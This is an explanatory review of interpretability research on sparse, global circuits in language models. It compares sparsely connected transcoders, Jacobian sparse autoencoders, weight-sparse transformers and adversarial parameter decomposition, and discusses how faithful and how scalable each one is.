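In an ordinary cross-layer transcoder, a feature tends to depend slightly on a long tail of earlier features, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect. One researcher built a sparsely connected version, which Turner and colleagues describe as targeting interference directly. It adds a learned mask with an entry of 1 or 0 for every virtual weight V:

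input to target = sum over earlier features of (mask × V × source activation)

Suppose three sources each have an activation of 2, and their virtual weights to a target are 1.1, −0.9 and 0.05. If the mask keeps only the first two, the target's input is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The mask is the same for every text, so two features are either always or never connected.

Each training step runs the replacement model twice. In the ordinary pass, every feature takes the original model's activations as input, as in any transcoder. In the sparse pass, a feature receives only what its connected earlier features contribute, so errors in early layers carry over into later ones. The loss combines the reconstruction error of both passes, a term meant to keep the sparse pass faithful to the original model's circuits, and a penalty on the number of connections. The ordinary pass is included because training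 on the sparse pass alone would probably be unstable and might produce a model that reaches the same activations by a different mechanism.

The researcher claims that this gives sparse global virtual weights. A connection between features that are never relevant to each other adds to the penalty and improves nothing, so training should remove it. A strong inhibitory connection can remain, because without it the target would activate when it shouldn't, raising the reconstruction error. TWERA, by contrast, gives such a connection a score of zero.

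The sparse pass still takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model. Every feature also receives the first layer's input without a mask, so the direct connections from the text to the features aren't sparse.

The only results are preliminary and come from Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed well above that of ordinary dictionaries even with every connection included, because the sparse pass leaves out the error terms and the errors compound. Many features were also dead, meaning they were never active on about a million test tokens. In the run the researcher examined, a typical live feature had about 100 connections, and one that responds to capitalised words after "of" had 169. Most of the 12 features inspected made sense, but the researcher doubted that they gave much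 more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries would, and had not compared the two. A clear benefit might require fewer than 20 connections per feature.

Scaling up is difficult because the mask needs an entry for every pair of features. One proposed remedy is to select about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature using coactivation statistics, then train the mask only on those. But this could discard strong inhibitors before training. The choice of features can also increase the number of connections needed. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a target that responds to animals needs a connection from each.

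In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) penalise connections without removing them. They train one sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output. The training loss includes the sum of the absolute values in the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each output feature with respect to each input feature. Training therefore favours features for which a few of these derivatives are large and the rest are small.

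The small derivatives are not zero, so anyone drawing a circuit still has to choose a cut-off. The large derivatives can also belong to different pairs of features on different tokens, so the method gives a sparse description of what the layer does on each token rather than one fixed list of connections. It also constrains the model less, which may be why it reduces performance less. Farnik and colleagues report that it preserved the language model's performance about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders do.

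### Language models with mostly zero weights

A more drastic option is to make the language model itself sparse, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The constraint covered every weight and bias, including the token embeddings. Where they also limited activations, they kept only about a quarter nonzero.

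The units of explanation are the model's own neurons, attention channels and residual stream channels (single dimensions of the stream), rather than transcoder features. Because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the model can't easily spread one concept over many channels.

To see whether this made behaviour easier to trace, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between its units. At any given accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit's units from the full model badly damaged its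 performance on the task.

The smallest circuit they describe has 12 units and 9 edges, and it determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

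Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list in code with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 on each open bracket and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has dropped to 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict a single bracket. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake on a flat list.

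Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in practice, and confirmed that the unpruned model also fails on long lists. This is some of the best evidence for their approach, because they used a description of the mechanism to predict errors on inputs they had not used to find it.

### What sparsity costs, and how much it makes global

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

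In the announcement of this work, the team calls its circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". The circuits are global in that one circuit covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. Each was still extracted for a single narrow kind of text. To read the model without choosing a task first, one would have to account for every edge of the units involved:

| Circuit | Edges between its main components and the rest of the network |
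|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 100 |
| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for further components left out of the main account |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about understanding the string circuit from its weights alone, but expect the other two circuits to be difficult to understand without examples from the task. They also checked the string circuit's units on the full range of training text and found that only some had exactly one meaning.

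*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated pipeline built on a language model to test whether single weights are understandable across the whole training distribution, and concludes that they appear to be.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the team behind the sparse models, lists the absence of interference weights as a big advantage of the approach. Virtual weights in an ordinary model share parameters, but each connection between a neuron and a channel in a weight-sparse model has its own parameter, so training can correct it separately. The advantage is less certain where a unit still has several meanings, as Gao and colleagues find in circuits for harder tasks, because a weight out of such a unit applies to all of its meanings, including any it harms.

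### Small circuits that the full model does not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the experiment on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same accuracy. In the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

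Drori then tested whether the full model used the circuits that the search had found. One test replaced the pronoun task with a nonsensical one. After "when leo went to the woods", the right answer became "is" instead of "he", and with a girl's name it became "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for the real pronoun task. Training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that do other things.

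Other tests compared the same parts before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token, but it still works because the only remaining units it copies from are active on names and almost nowhere else. Another unit is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names after pruning.

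The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the target accuracy, many found only the wrong rule, the one based on the second name.

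Normalisation is part of the explanation. Pruning makes the residual stream vector shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number. If pruning leaves a tenth of the push towards the right answer but also shrinks the vector to a tenth of its length, normalisation restores the push to full strength. When Drori held the denominators at their original values, the circuits became much larger. The circuits then generalised better in one model and worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

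Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training. Some of the damage may come from setting the removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits, instead of to their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done. Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter who had run similar experiments was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but thought the comparison of units before and after pruning was very clear.

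Training sets the few nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model, and they stay the same whichever circuit a search picks out. Drori's tests don't show that those weights are wrong. They do undermine the inference that, because a small circuit can do a task, the model does it the same way. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because predictions based on it held in the full model.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied to Drori that the problem is general, because in a large enough network one can get nearly any result by removing a well-chosen set of parts whose effects cancel. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to remove, and looking for a circuit that works whatever the adversary chooses.

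### Splitting up the parameters of an existing model

Braun and colleagues build this adversary into their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They don't train a new language model or replace its layers. They write each weight matrix of a trained model as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction and writes a single direction:

output of a subcomponent = (read vector · input) × write vector

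The subcomponents and a small remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms in superposition.

A second network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with a value of 1 has to stay, while one with a value of 0 should be removable, fully or partly and in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the model's output. Training tests this with random removals and with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. Penalties keep the number of important subcomponents on each token low and discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

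The phrase "in any combination" makes the test strict. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a weaker test would classify both as unimportant. Removing only one would change the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition ended up using 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token needs only 205 of them. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder gives a loss of 2.72, and using only those with any importance on each token gives 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the sparse account leaves out much of what the model learned later.

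The decomposition also doesn't fully meet its own standard. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 nats when an adversary takes 20 steps to find the most damaging removals, and 40 nats when it takes 320. Braun and colleagues want to make the decomposition more robust, but not completely robust, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference in parts of the network that a prompt doesn't use.

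An adversary can greatly change how many subcomponents a search finds necessary. For example, the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Without an adversary, the search finds six necessary subcomponents. Two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely, and the other four encode that a princess is female. These six alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but an adversary that can wholly or partly restore any of the other subcomponents reduces it to less than 0.0005. The six can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. A search with an adversary finds 150 subcomponents, and with these the probability is still 0.443 against the adversary.

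The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Braun and colleagues hope to build on such overlaps. If unimportant subcomponents are harmless in any combination, then the subcomponents for both prompts together should still give the right output on each. One could then merge the explanations of single prompts into explanations of wider ranges of text. They haven't shown that their decomposition is robust enough for this.

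The researchers also tested one subcomponent by editing the original model. The subcomponent is important on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and they changed its write vector to point towards the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit changed the model's real parameters and had roughly the predicted effect across many texts. A transcoder feature can't be tested this way because it isn't part of the original model.

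### Components are not yet connections

VPD makes the parts of the model global, but not all the connections between them. Its graphs use derivatives that hold only for the prompt being analyzed. VPD also keeps the model's MLP neurons, so effects that pass through them still vary with context. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show influence but not the function that turns one subcomponent's activity into another's. A preliminary analysis suggests that these functions tend to be fairly simple.

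Attention is the exception, and here they come closer to a global weight than most earlier work. For each pair of query and key subcomponents, they calculate an interaction strength from the parameters for each head and token distance. They use data only for the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. One pair, whose members are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. The researchers inferred that this pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing the others barely changed it.

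Another pair links the word "it" to later verbs such as "is" and "seems". This connection can be strong even when the two words are unrelated and in different sentences. In those cases, the fixed weight correctly describes what the head does, although the connection probably isn't useful.

Subcomponents in different layers are connected through the residual stream, so they have virtual weights, as features do. In this model, almost 10,000 subcomponents each have a read or write vector in a stream of 768 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Turner and colleagues therefore expect the virtual weights between such components to show the same kinds of interference as those between features. Braun and colleagues' measurements also suggest interference. They distinguish how strongly a subcomponent responds from how much it matters, because superposition produces more responses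 than the output depends on. VPD identifies which subcomponents matter on a token, but does not remove the useless virtual weights between them.

The approaches therefore differ in what they hold fixed:

| Approach | The same on every input | Still depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected transcoder | Which features are connected, and their virtual weights | Attention patterns and normalisation, both taken from the original model |
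| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | The features | Which connections are strong |
| Weight-sparse transformer | All connections between neurons and channels | Attention patterns and normalisation, computed by the sparse model |
| Parameter decomposition | The subcomponents and their virtual weights, including useless ones | Which subcomponents matter, and their effects through MLP neurons |

### Whether training finds sparsity or imposes it

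Training forces a weight-sparse transformer to have few connections, so those connections are evidence about ordinary models only if both kinds of model work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues think the two kinds may share circuit patterns, and report that largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict. This is weak evidence of shared circuits, since two models that work quite differently could predict the same tokens poorly.

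The researchers tested the link more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Part of the training runs a mixture of layers from both models and penalises departures from the ordinary model's predictions. They then changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results show that the ordinary model contains information that these sparse-model channels represent, but not that it connects this information through the same few weights.

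A sparsely connected transcoder has a milder form of the same problem. It has to match the original model's activations at every layer, but the penalty can still favor a shortcut, as it did when CLTs learned a lookup table. Nobody has yet checked whether the transcoder's remaining connections predict the effects of interventions on the original model.

Controls can help show whether sparsity comes from the model or from the method. If a method finds equally sparse structure where training has put none, the sparsity comes from the method. Drori's nonsense task is one such control, and the pruning search fails it. Farnik and colleagues ran another, applying their autoencoders to a trained language model and to a version of it with random parameters. They found more sparsity in the trained model and concluded that models acquire sparse computation through learning. A reader of *Jacobian Sparse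 Autoencoders* objected that the method seems to make the autoencoders' computation sparse, and not the language model's. The method does leave the language model's weights unchanged. But the autoencoders were trained the same way on both models, so at least part of the difference in sparsity must come from what the language model learned.

Ordinary models may also need fewer neurons for each behaviour than researchers once assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. Dictionary learning can't have produced this sparsity, because their method doesn't use it. However, the result is about how many neurons a behaviour needs, and doesn't show how many of the weights between them are useful.

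For parameter decomposition, the most relevant check is whether the number of subcomponents used grows when more are available. Transcoders with larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into many narrow ones. When Braun and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, the number it used stayed about the same, which suggests that this number reflects something in the model. The form of the subcomponents is still partly the researchers' choice. They require each one to read and write a single direction and penalise those that are important on many tokens, but they have no reason to think that these are the best definitions of a simple part. The loss of 2.94 also limits the conclusion, because whatever the model uses to lower it to 2.71 may not be sparse in these components at all.
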